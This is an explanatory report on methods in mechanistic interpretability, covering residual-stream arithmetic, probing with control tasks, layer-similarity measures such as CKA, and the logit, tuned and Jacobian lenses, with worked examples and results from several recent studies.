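# Measuring how language model layers track targets, resolve conflicting inputs and respond to disturbance

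## Layers, activations and the three things measured

A large language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. It computes these probabilities with a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3, each of which changes long lists of numbers and passes them to the next. Training determines how each layer changes the numbers, so the engineers who built a model can print any of its internal values and still not know what the value stands for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by inspecting internal values and by altering them while the model runs.

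Much of this work addresses three questions about layers: how closely a layer's output follows a given target, how layers resolve inputs that contradict each other, and how far a disturbance changes what comes after it. This report calls these tracking, integration and bounding. Each label covers a family of tests that different groups devised for different purposes, and together they are not an established set. The wider field has no agreed set of tests either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, still calls for standardised evaluation protocols.

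### From tokens to logits

The model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table called the embedding matrix turns each token into a vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, that vector has 4,096 numbers.

Every token position keeps a vector of this width through every layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and each layer adds its results to it. They developed this view on toy models with at most two layers, and it has since become the usual way to describe full-sized models. An activation is the value of an internal vector like this one on a particular input. Here it usually means the residual stream after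 a given layer.

Each layer has two parts, an attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer. With h(l) for the residual stream after layer l, the next layer computes

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + feed-forward output.

The feed-forward sublayer takes the stream as input after attention has added its output. Suppose the stream consisted of only two numbers, (2, 1). Attention adds (0.5, −1), which gives (2.5, 0). The feed-forward sublayer then adds (0.5, 1), so the stream leaves the layer as (3, 1).

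Only attention lets one position influence another. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query vector and takes its dot product with the key vectors of that position and every earlier one. A softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to sum the value vectors of the same positions, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the stream. The feed-forward sublayer processes each position separately. It expands the vector, often to four times its width, applies a nonlinear function to each number and shrinks the result back to the original width. As a rough division, Barez and colleagues attribute the movement of information between positions to attention, and much of the transformation of features and recall of facts to the feed-forward sublayers.

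The model normalises the input to each sublayer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two common methods. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Leaving the learned scale aside, RMSNorm turns both (3, 1) and (6, 2) into about (1.34, 0.45). A push of a given size therefore has a larger effect on a short activation than on a long one.

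Descriptions of the update often omit normalisation, as the formula above does. Barez and colleagues justify this by noting that, for a fixed input, normalisation is close to a simple rescaling, most of which the neighbouring weights can absorb. Omitting it is fine for describing the update, but less safe when an experimenter edits the activation, because the rescaling factor then changes too.

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For example, in a vocabulary of two words, "green" might have the vector (0.5, 0.5) and "purple" the vector (0, 1). If we ignore the final normalisation, a stream of (3, 1) gives green a logit of 2 and purple a logit of 1, so their probabilities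 are about 0.73 and 0.27.

Some recent models no longer fit the simple formula. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of open models, with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, in which the Chinese lab DeepSeek replaced the plain addition. These models carry several residual streams in parallel. Each sublayer takes a weighted blend of the streams as its input, and its output is spread back over all of them. A separate matrix mixes the streams with one another. Its entries are never negative and each row and column sums to one, so mixing cannot lengthen the state. The *Motif 3* (2026) model has four such streams. Peng, Rai and colleagues, who trained a small model of this type to study it in *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), point out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. In a four-stream model, "the activation after layer 20" means four vectors, so a method built for one has to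 be adapted.

### Measuring a vector

Elhage and colleagues observe that the residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate it, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. There is no particular reason, then, to expect a single entry in the vector to mean anything by itself, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a vector of length one. The projection of an activation onto a direction is a single number, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. For the activation (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

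An experimenter can change the projection without changing the rest of the activation. Adding two units of the direction raises the projection from 2.6 to 4.6 and moves the activation to (4.2, 2.6). The part of the activation at right angles to the direction stays at (1.44, −1.08).

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, regardless of their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and ranges from −1 for opposite vectors through 0 for perpendicular vectors to 1 for vectors that point the same way. The activation (3, 1) has length 3.16, so its cosine similarity with (0.6, 0.8) is 2.6 / 3.16, or about 0.82. Doubling the activation to (6, 2) doubles the projection but does not change the cosine. Whether a value is high depends on the width of the stream. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths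 of zero, so 0.2 is far above chance there, though it would mean little in two dimensions.

The usual measure for outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities before and after a change. It is the sum, over all tokens, of the old probability times the logarithm of the old probability divided by the new one. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. If green and purple start at 0.8 and 0.2 and an edit moves them to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.09, although green is still the answer. If the edit moves them to 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the divergence is 0.33. Swapping the old and new probabilities in this second case gives 0.38.

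For Peng and colleagues, KL divergence was more practical than counting changed answers because their model passed the knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, which left almost no correct answers to overturn. KL divergence still measured how much each edit shifted the whole distribution.

The last tool is the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the effect of a small change in one activation on a later one. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, treat depth as a kind of time, each layer being one step, and compute the Jacobian of each step. For Llama 3.1 8B this is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, nearly 17 million. Two dimensions are enough to see how it works. Let a layer turn (x, y) into (x + y², y/2), so that (3, 1) becomes (4, 0.5). At that point the Jacobian is

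| | per unit of x | per unit of y |
|---|---|---|
| change in first output | 1 | 2 |
| change in second output | 0 | 0.5 |

The same layer can amplify a disturbance in one direction and damp it in another. If the input changes by (0, 0.1), the output change predicted from the table is (0.2, 0.05). The true change is (0.21, 0.05), so the disturbance roughly doubles in length. If the input changes by (−0.2, 0.1) instead, the predicted output change is (0, 0.05), which is less than a quarter as long as the input change.

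The prediction fails for large changes. According to the table, a push of (0, 2) should shift the first output by 4, but it shifts it by 8. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) stresses that the prediction holds only locally and cautions that the mean of many Jacobians need not behave like any one of them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) compute Jacobians from an intermediate layer at one token position to the final layer at that position and all later ones, because attention passes a disturbance forward through the text.

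### One prompt, three questions

*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) includes an experiment on how the stated authority of a claim affects a model's answer. One prompt is "The grass is definitely purple. What color is the grass?", followed by "Answer: The grass is" so that the next token is the colour. One of the models was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba with 28 layers, and layer 20 was one of the places where they measured it.

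Tracking is how well one can recover a target from a layer's activation, or how closely the activation approaches a target that someone has set. For example, one might ask whether the claim can be read at layer 20. The answer depends on the token position. At the word "purple", the embedding already identifies the colour before any layer has run. At the last position, information about the colour can only have arrived through attention, so finding it there is more informative.

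Integration is the way layers combine several inputs into one state, and contradiction tests it most sharply. In the example, the prompt claims purple, while "green" appears nowhere in the prompt and has to come from the model's weights. A researcher must first check that the model answers "green" when the claim is absent, because otherwise there is no conflict to study. A simple score is then the logit for "purple" minus the logit for "green", which was −1 in the two-word example.

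Bounding is the degree to which the effect of a disturbance stays limited as it passes through later layers. How far one can push the activation before the answer changes depends on the direction of the push. In the two-word example, with no layers left to run, the stream at (3, 1) favours green. A push along (0, 1) changes the answer to purple once its length exceeds 2. Along (0.6, 0.8) the length must exceed 10, and along (1, 0) no push changes the answer.

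To turn such a question into a measurement, one has to state an activation site, a token position, a target, a score and a control. For the grass prompt the choices could look like this:

| | Site and position | Target | Score | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | After layer 20, last token | The colour in the claim | Accuracy of a small classifier on new prompts | The same classifier with shuffled labels |
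| Integration | After each layer, last token | Purple against green | Purple's logit minus green's | A claim that agrees with memory |
| Bounding | Push after layer 20, last token; effect at the output | The undisturbed output | KL divergence, or the push length at which the answer flips | A random direction of equal length |

Every cell can change the result. "Layer 20" is ambiguous because some papers count layers from zero and others from one, and because the stream between the two sublayers is a separate site. Depth also matters. Kowshik and Loftus (2024), in *Transformer Stages*, summarise research that finds four stages in the stack, from assembling tokens into meaningful units to sharpening the final prediction. The control separates the effect of this particular direction from the effect of any push of that size. Barez and colleagues include random directions among the baselines in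 their recommended protocol, which begins by fixing the model, the layers and the behaviour under study.

### Readable, able to change the answer, in use

Suppose a researcher finds a direction at layer 20 that reveals the claimed colour. This could be taken to support three different claims: that the information is readable at this layer, that changing it can alter the output, and that the unedited model uses it to answer. The first two can each be true without the other, and neither implies the third. For example, imagine an activation with three numbers, a, b and c. The number a is 1 whenever the prompt claims purple and 0 otherwise, so a classifier could read the claim from it perfectly, but no later layer takes it as input. The number b is 0 on every ordinary prompt, but if an experimenter set it to 5, the later layers would produce "purple". The number c changes with the claim, and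 it is the only one of the three that the later layers normally use to produce the answer.

Real models also contain information that a classifier can read but the model does not use. In the experiments of *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing features on which only the classifier relied disrupted the classifier's readings but did not change the model's behaviour. Words like "encodes" and "represents" tend to hide this difference. In 2023, the philosopher Harding proposed reserving "represents" for information that the system uses to perform the task in question. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses this criterion.

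Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort the evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. A classifier's accuracy is an association. It shows only that the property can be decoded at that layer, because something in an earlier layer may shape both the activation and the answer. Editing the activation is an intervention, which supports a claim about the effect of that edit on the prompts tested. The top rung is the counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened on a particular prompt under an edit that nobody made. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

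Evidence that the unedited model uses a value also comes from interventions, so it has no rung of its own. It differs from evidence of influence in which values the experimenter inserts. Setting b to 5 puts the model in a state it never reaches by itself. Swapping the value of c between two ordinary prompts, one that claims purple and one that does not, inserts only values the model produces anyway. If the answer changes to match the swapped value, the natural variation in c is contributing to the choice. Shih and colleagues make the same distinction. They take a successful push along a direction as proof that the direction can influence the output, but they require a swap of naturally occurring values before concluding that the unedited model uses it.

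## Reading a known target from a layer with probes and similarity scores

To find out whether information is readable at a layer, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts a property from the layer's activations. They leave the language model unchanged. They must choose the property in advance and have examples labelled with it, unlike with methods that translate an activation into words from the model's vocabulary.

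For a property with two values, the usual choice is logistic regression. It computes

p = sigmoid(w · h + b),

where h is the activation, w is a vector of weights, b is a single number, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for examples that have the property and low for those that lack it. Because p depends on h only through w · h, a linear probe uses a single direction, and nothing at right angles to it affects the result.

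### A layer sweep, step by step

In a layer sweep, researchers train the same kind of probe at many depths and compare the scores. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ran one on Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation. The 100 prompts asked for mildly questionable content, such as a message with an unkind premise. The model sometimes answered and sometimes asked a clarifying question. The sweep tested whether a probe could predict which it would do from its activations before it wrote the first word.

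A panel of language models labeled each of the 100 responses, and the most common verdict was "clarifying question" for 42 of them. Jalal-Kamali then ran each prompt through the model, saved the residual stream at the last prompt token in every fourth layer, and trained a separate logistic regression on the 100 activations from each of these layers.

With 8,192 weights and only 100 examples, a probe can fit any labels perfectly, including random ones, so only its score on unseen prompts is informative. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the prompts into five groups, trains the probe on four and scores it on the fifth, repeating this until each group has been scored. Activations from the same text must all go in the same group, because they resemble each other and splitting them would put near-copies of training examples in the test group.

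The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, for which guessing gives 0.5 even when one class is larger. It was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, and it stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. To check whether chance could explain these scores, Jalal-Kamali shuffled the labels and repeated the procedure 200 times per layer. The score passed this test at every probed layer from layer 4 on, and from layer 16 on it exceeded the scores from all 200 shuffled runs. The 0.63 at layer 0 is weak evidence that anything is readable there.

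The highest score was 0.866, but this does not single out the layer that reached it as the place where the model decides. With 100 prompts, a score near 0.85 has a standard error of almost 0.04, which is about the range of scores across the whole plateau. The scores support only the claim that the split becomes easier to read over the first half of the layers and then remains readable.

Rankings are even less informative when scores tie at the ceiling. If ten layers all score 99% or more on 200 test items, one or two items decide which layer comes first. Nearly equal top scores are enough to make the ranking unstable. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) found that resampling the test items moved the best layer across 26% of the stack in the median case and 83% in the worst. Noël recommends reporting the whole distribution of best layers, and Barez and colleagues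 ask for the trend across layers as well as the peak.

### Ruling out other explanations

A probe can beat shuffled labels and still show little about the layer, for instance because it has learned the task itself from simpler information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem in ELMo, an older language model with two recurrent layers. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb. For comparison, they devised a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Dog" might always count as an adverb. No grammar connects these tags, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define

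selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% on the real tags but 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra 0.1 points on the real tags are not evidence that ELMo contains richer information, because a probe this flexible can memorise most of the vocabulary.

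Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The table includes an untrained control, a recurrent network with random weights that runs on ELMo's word vectors.

| | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Hidden-layer probe: accuracy | Hidden-layer probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
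| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Probes on the second layer are less accurate than probes on the first and hardly more accurate than probes on an untrained network, which has learned nothing about context, but they are clearly more selective than both. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer and the untrained network, and that probes there rely on it. The untrained network is worth including in any sweep because whatever a probe can extract from it does not depend on what the trained layers have learned.

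A high score on a control task may not be due to the probe itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a model by prompting it. The method scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot contain information about random labels. In a control task the word determines the label, and the activation usually contains the word, so it can also contain information about the label.

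Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. They count the bits it takes to send the labels to someone who has only the activations. In the online version, sender and receiver train the same probe on a first batch of labels, use its probabilities to encode the next batch, retrain on everything so far and continue. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.9 takes 0.15 bits to send, and one at 0.1 takes 3.3 bits. A probe that has to memorise the label for each word gives many correct labels low probabilities early on, so it needs more bits even if it ends up accurate.

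Accuracy and code length give different results at ELMo's lowest layer, which contains word vectors without context. A probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. But Voita and Titov report that the code for the random tags was much longer, at 302 kilobits against 173 for the real tags. The real tags were therefore easier to learn, even though the probe's final accuracy on them was lower.

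In long texts, position can be a shortcut too. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took the activation at each token of a chain of thought (the steps a model writes before its answer) and inserted it into a separate run in which the model had to answer the same question directly. Linear probes predicted whether that run would give the right answer, with a mean AUROC across 25 tasks of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

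However, activations from early in a chain produce the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only an activation's position in the chain. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to test this and trained new probes on each. Giving every position a fixed random label led to a mean AUROC of 0.62 for Llama, so position is partly readable from the activations. Shuffling the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate, led to 0.55. The original probes beat this within-position control on every task in both models, though Qwen's probe reached an AUROC of only 0.52 on Causal Judgement.

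The probe scores in Jalal-Kamali's sweep may instead reflect how ambiguous the prompts are. Prompts that draw a clarifying question tend to be more ambiguous, and any competent model may represent that ambiguity whether or not it is about to ask. Jalal-Kamali therefore trained the same kind of probe on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that read the same prompts but had not produced the responses. This probe scored 0.72, so much of the large model's score is available from the prompts alone, and only the remaining 14 points are evidence of something specific to the large model. Jalal-Kamali acknowledges that even part of this margin may come from a larger model reading the same prompt in more detail. A model of similar size that responds differently to these prompts would be a stricter control. To test separately whether the large model uses the split, Jalal-Kamali added and deleted the direction.

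A baseline can also use no activations. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tried to read the path a model had not chosen in a small symbolic world. The preregistered probe had an accuracy of 0.020 on pairs of worlds, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's visible choice had 0.195. In a follow-up, Sion found that knowing the chosen option can reveal the other by elimination. A redesigned test prevented this, and the probe's accuracy was 0.521, indistinguishable from chance (0.5).

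### How prompts shape the direction and the profile

Many studies compute a direction as a difference of means instead of training a probe. They take the average activation on prompts that have some property and subtract the average on prompts that lack it. Some researchers use this to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested, comparing prompts that announce an evaluation with prompts that read like ordinary use.

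Noël varied only the wording of such prompts, pairing each of six ways to announce an evaluation with each of six ways to suggest ordinary use. All 36 pairs were wrapped around identical task text. Two directions from the same pair, computed on separate halves of the items, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. For directions from different pairs, the similarity was 0.37. A similarity of 0.37 is well above chance in a space with this many dimensions, so the directions have something in common, but most of each one reflects the wording.

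The wording can change a study's conclusion. Noël compared four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and scored how well each direction separated a fixed set of test prompts. Changing the ordinary-use wording while keeping the evaluation wording the same moved the correlation between score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Four models are a small sample, but both positive and negative correlations appeared again in two other model families. Adding test items hardly helps, and Noël estimates that comparing models takes about nine pairs of wordings, assuming fairly large differences between the models.

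A classifier that used only which words occur in the test prompts, without any language model, also told them apart with an AUROC of 0.993. When Noël randomised the labels that give an earlier study's direction its meaning, the resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. Models may still recognise tests, but a high score for one direction is poor evidence that they do.

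Each study has to test how far a direction carries over to other prompts. Jalal-Kamali computed a direction from each half of the 100 prompts and found that the two had a cosine similarity of 0.82, which indicates stability only within one type of prompt. Mehrafarin and Konstas applied each task's probe to the other 24 tasks. The probes beat chance in 587 of 600 pairs for each model, but Llama's mean AUROC fell from 0.84 on the probe's own task to 0.71 on other tasks of the same type and 0.65 on tasks of a different type.

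Depth profiles also depend on the prompt. In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) probed the 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B using short texts. Properties of single objects, such as whether an apple is edible, were most readable at layers 2 to 7. Relations between two objects were most readable at layers 8 to 12, and the validity of four-part analogies at layers 10 to 15. The harder invalid analogies kept both word pairs but reversed the order within one, as in "Like a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg", so a probe could not detect them from either pair alone.

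These results fit the idea that layers build from simple to abstract, though the ranges for relations and analogies overlap too much to firmly separate the two. Other results fit it less well. When Bogdan added about 100 words of filler and probed the last filler word, the same simple facts peaked in deeper layers. In the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B, relations and analogies each peaked twice, at layers 12 to 16 and at layers 25 to 33. A statement like "relations are at layer 10" therefore holds only for the model, kind of text and token position tested.

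### Continuous targets and belief states

If the target is a number or a vector, the probe is a linear regression. Its usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the regression predicts, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the mean. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) adapts the control task to this case by randomly permuting the targets and computing

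probe error reduction = 1 − error on the real targets / error on the permuted targets.

The result is 0 if the probe does no better than on permuted targets.

For one kind of continuous target, theory predicts the exact value on every input. Suppose a hidden source generates the text, and an ideal reader knows how the source works but cannot see which state it is in. The reader's belief is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether models trained to predict the next token track this belief. After token x, the belief η becomes

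η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**),

where each entry of the matrix T(x) is the probability of moving from one given state to another while producing x. The column of ones, **1**, makes the new probabilities sum to one.

One of their examples is a source that repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit. At the start, the reader gives each of the three steps a probability of 1/3. After reading 01, the reader knows that a random bit comes next. After reading 10, the next token is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability. The next token is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases. But if it is 0, a reader who started with 01 knows that the token after it will be 0, while a reader who started with 10 knows that it will be 1. A good predictor has to distinguish the two situations even while its next-token prediction is the same for both.

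Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on text from such sources and fitted the regression b ≈ Wa + c, where a is an activation and b is the ideal reader's belief. When a source has three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle. For one such source, called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal. The regression recovered this fractal from the 64 numbers of the final residual stream, and still recovered it on unseen data when fitted on only 20% of the examples. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary data.

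A second process has 36 possible beliefs, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. The regression failed on each individual layer and succeeded only when the activations of all layers were joined into one vector. Someone probing one layer at a time would have concluded that the information was missing. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the ideal ones with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The model had therefore kept more information than it needed to predict the next token. However, all of the sources had only three to five states and two or three different tokens, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the models use each belief to compute the next one.

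The result also depends on exactly where the activations are read. On Mess3 data, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) finds the predicted fractal only in the final layer's output, and a different one between the attention and feed-forward sublayers.

Natural language has far too many hidden variables for a model to give every combination its own dimension. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes that independent variables occupy separate, perpendicular subspaces. Three variables with three states each would then need 6 dimensions, instead of the 27 needed to represent every combination jointly. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that when Llama 3.2, a pretrained model, reads numbers drawn from a random distribution, its activations for different means lie along a curved shape, so a single straight direction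 can only approximate such a target.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts without knowing the hidden states in advance. Features can form such a shape by accident, so Levinson tested whether an activation's position within the shape predicted more than any single feature did. Five of 13 candidates passed on at least one set of samples, and none of the artificial comparison clusters did.

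*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) combined realistic text with a known hidden variable. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions at each token. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours. A small transformer then learned from the text alone. A regression on the activations at its best layer predicted an ideal reader's belief about the active direction with an R² of 0.49.

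As a control, Jerpelea trained another model on text in which the active direction could jump to any of the other seven, so there was no ring to learn. It reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the 0.49 can come from recognising the current direction in the recent text, and only about 0.08 from knowing the ring. Consistent with this, the two models tied on the part of each document before the first switch, where knowing the ring doesn't help.

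The average activations for the eight directions also formed a ring, but Jerpelea points out that traces of the previous direction alone could produce one, because the previous direction was always a neighbour of the current one. With only text from before the first switch, the ring no longer appeared on the two main axes of variation. A weaker ring remained, in that a circle fitted in the true order explained 38% of the variance among the averages, more than a circle fitted in any of the 2,519 other possible orders.

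### Comparing layers without labels

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues popularised for neural networks in 2019, compares two sets of activations directly. The researcher runs the same inputs through both layers, stores the activations as the rows of two matrices X and Y, and subtracts the mean from each column. The common linear version is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

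where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives a more intuitive reading. For each layer, one makes a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs, and CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables. It ranges from 0 to 1 and does not change if one rotates a layer's activations or multiplies them all by the same number. The layers can differ in width. If Y contains a known target, such as the ideal reader's beliefs, CKA becomes another measure of tracking.

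Centered kernel alignment (CKA) can be very low for two layers that encode the same information if they scale their features differently. Suppose four inputs cover every combination of two yes/no properties. One layer represents the first property as ±10 and the second as ±1, and another layer does the reverse. A linear regression would predict either layer's activations perfectly from the other's, but their CKA is only 0.02. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) points out that CKA depends on how strongly both sets of activations vary along each axis. An ordinary regression is unaffected by the scaling of the activations it predicts from, because its weights can compensate. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), duplicated and redundant features also distort CKA.

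CKA can also be far too high. If two unrelated layers each produce 8,192 random numbers for each of 100 inputs, the activations for any two inputs are almost perpendicular within each layer. Both similarity tables then have large values on the diagonal and little elsewhere, so the CKA of the two layers is about 0.99. An unbiased variant corrects for this, and *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses the problem in detail.

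Neighbouring layers in a residual stream should have a high CKA simply because each layer adds to what is already there. A high value also doesn't show which properties two layers share. *Contravariance Theory* notes that the score covers only the sampled inputs, so two layers that look similar on ordinary factual prompts may still differ on prompts that contradict what the model has learned.

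## Reading a layer through the model's own vocabulary

A lens uses the model's own unembedding matrix to turn an activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so unlike a probe, it needs no labels. The highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of the activation.

### Three lenses

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, using GPT-2. It treats an activation from the middle of the stack as if it were the last one:

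logit lens(h) = softmax(W norm(h)),

where h is the residual stream after some layer, norm is the model's final normalisation and W is the unembedding matrix. The true final state is h plus everything the later layers add. The logit lens sets these additions to zero, so it assumes that a concept already lies along the direction it will have at the output.

Suppose instead that the remaining layers swap the stream's two numbers. The word vectors are the same as before, (0.5, 0.5) for green and (0, 1) for purple, and there is no normalisation. An activation of (1, 3) scores 2 for green and 3 for purple, so the logit lens gives purple. The remaining layers then change the activation to (3, 1), which scores 2 for green and 1 for purple, so the model answers green.

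Real models show similar failures. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, compared the average probability that the lens and the final layer give each token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times larger than the other, differed by 0.0068 bits. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens often returned the input token in more than half the layers.

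Their tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Ah + b)).

The vector b stands in for the average of the missing additions, and the matrix A corrects for changes of coordinates between layers. Training adjusts both to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. In the example above, training would set A to swap the two numbers. Belrose and colleagues also found the directions that most influenced the lens's output and removed them from the model's activations. These directions tended to have an unusually large influence on the model's own output too.

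The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from the AI company Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues derive the correction from the model's own causal effects instead of training it to match the output. For each layer they compute

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t),

where t is a token position and t′ is the same position or any later one. The readout is then

J-lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Jh)).

If J is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. In the example, J swaps the two numbers, so the lens correctly gives green.

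The average runs over one thousand 128-token prompts drawn from text that resembles pretraining data. Each prompt takes one forward pass, then one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream, each of which yields one row of the matrix. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that the public code sums over the later positions instead of averaging, and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt because their activations are atypical. The number of prompts did not matter much, and ten were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses in Anthropic's tests.

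A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with the particular use that prompt makes of it. Averaging is meant to isolate the general part. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* works out what survives. For a direction v,

‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_position(v) × ρ_context(v),

where a is the average size of the effect that a small push along v has on the final layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how far this effect stays the same across later positions and across contexts. A direction whose effect reverses from one context to the next nearly vanishes from J, however large the effect is each time. A concept can therefore be missing from the readout and still be present in the activation.

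### From a readout to a score

The simplest way to track a target with a lens is to record the rank of a chosen word at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and followed the ranks of 21, 42 and 49. They number layers from 0 to 100 by percentage depth. The number 21 reached first place around layer 71, followed by 42 around layer 79 and 49 only in the final layers. The calculation has to produce the numbers in this order, and neither 21 nor 42 appears in the prompt or the answer.

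Two other scores compare a layer with the model's output. One is the KL divergence between the final distribution and the lens's distribution at each layer. The other is the depth at which the final answer first ranks highest, though the model may not have settled on its answer at that point.

The depth at which an answer appears depends heavily on the lens. On a prompt about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but returned fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. Someone using only the tuned lens could conclude that the model had the answer at layer 38 without first representing Mars.

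The ranking of the lenses also depends on the measure. On KL divergence from the output, the tuned lens was the best of the three at every depth, while the J-lens was worse than even the uncorrected logit lens through most of the model. To test whether the lenses reveal unspoken steps, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They counted how often the concept was among a lens's top k tokens at any layer, for a range of k. The J-lens came first on all six sets and the tuned lens last. The J-lens's lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and larger on misspelled words, poetry and arithmetic.

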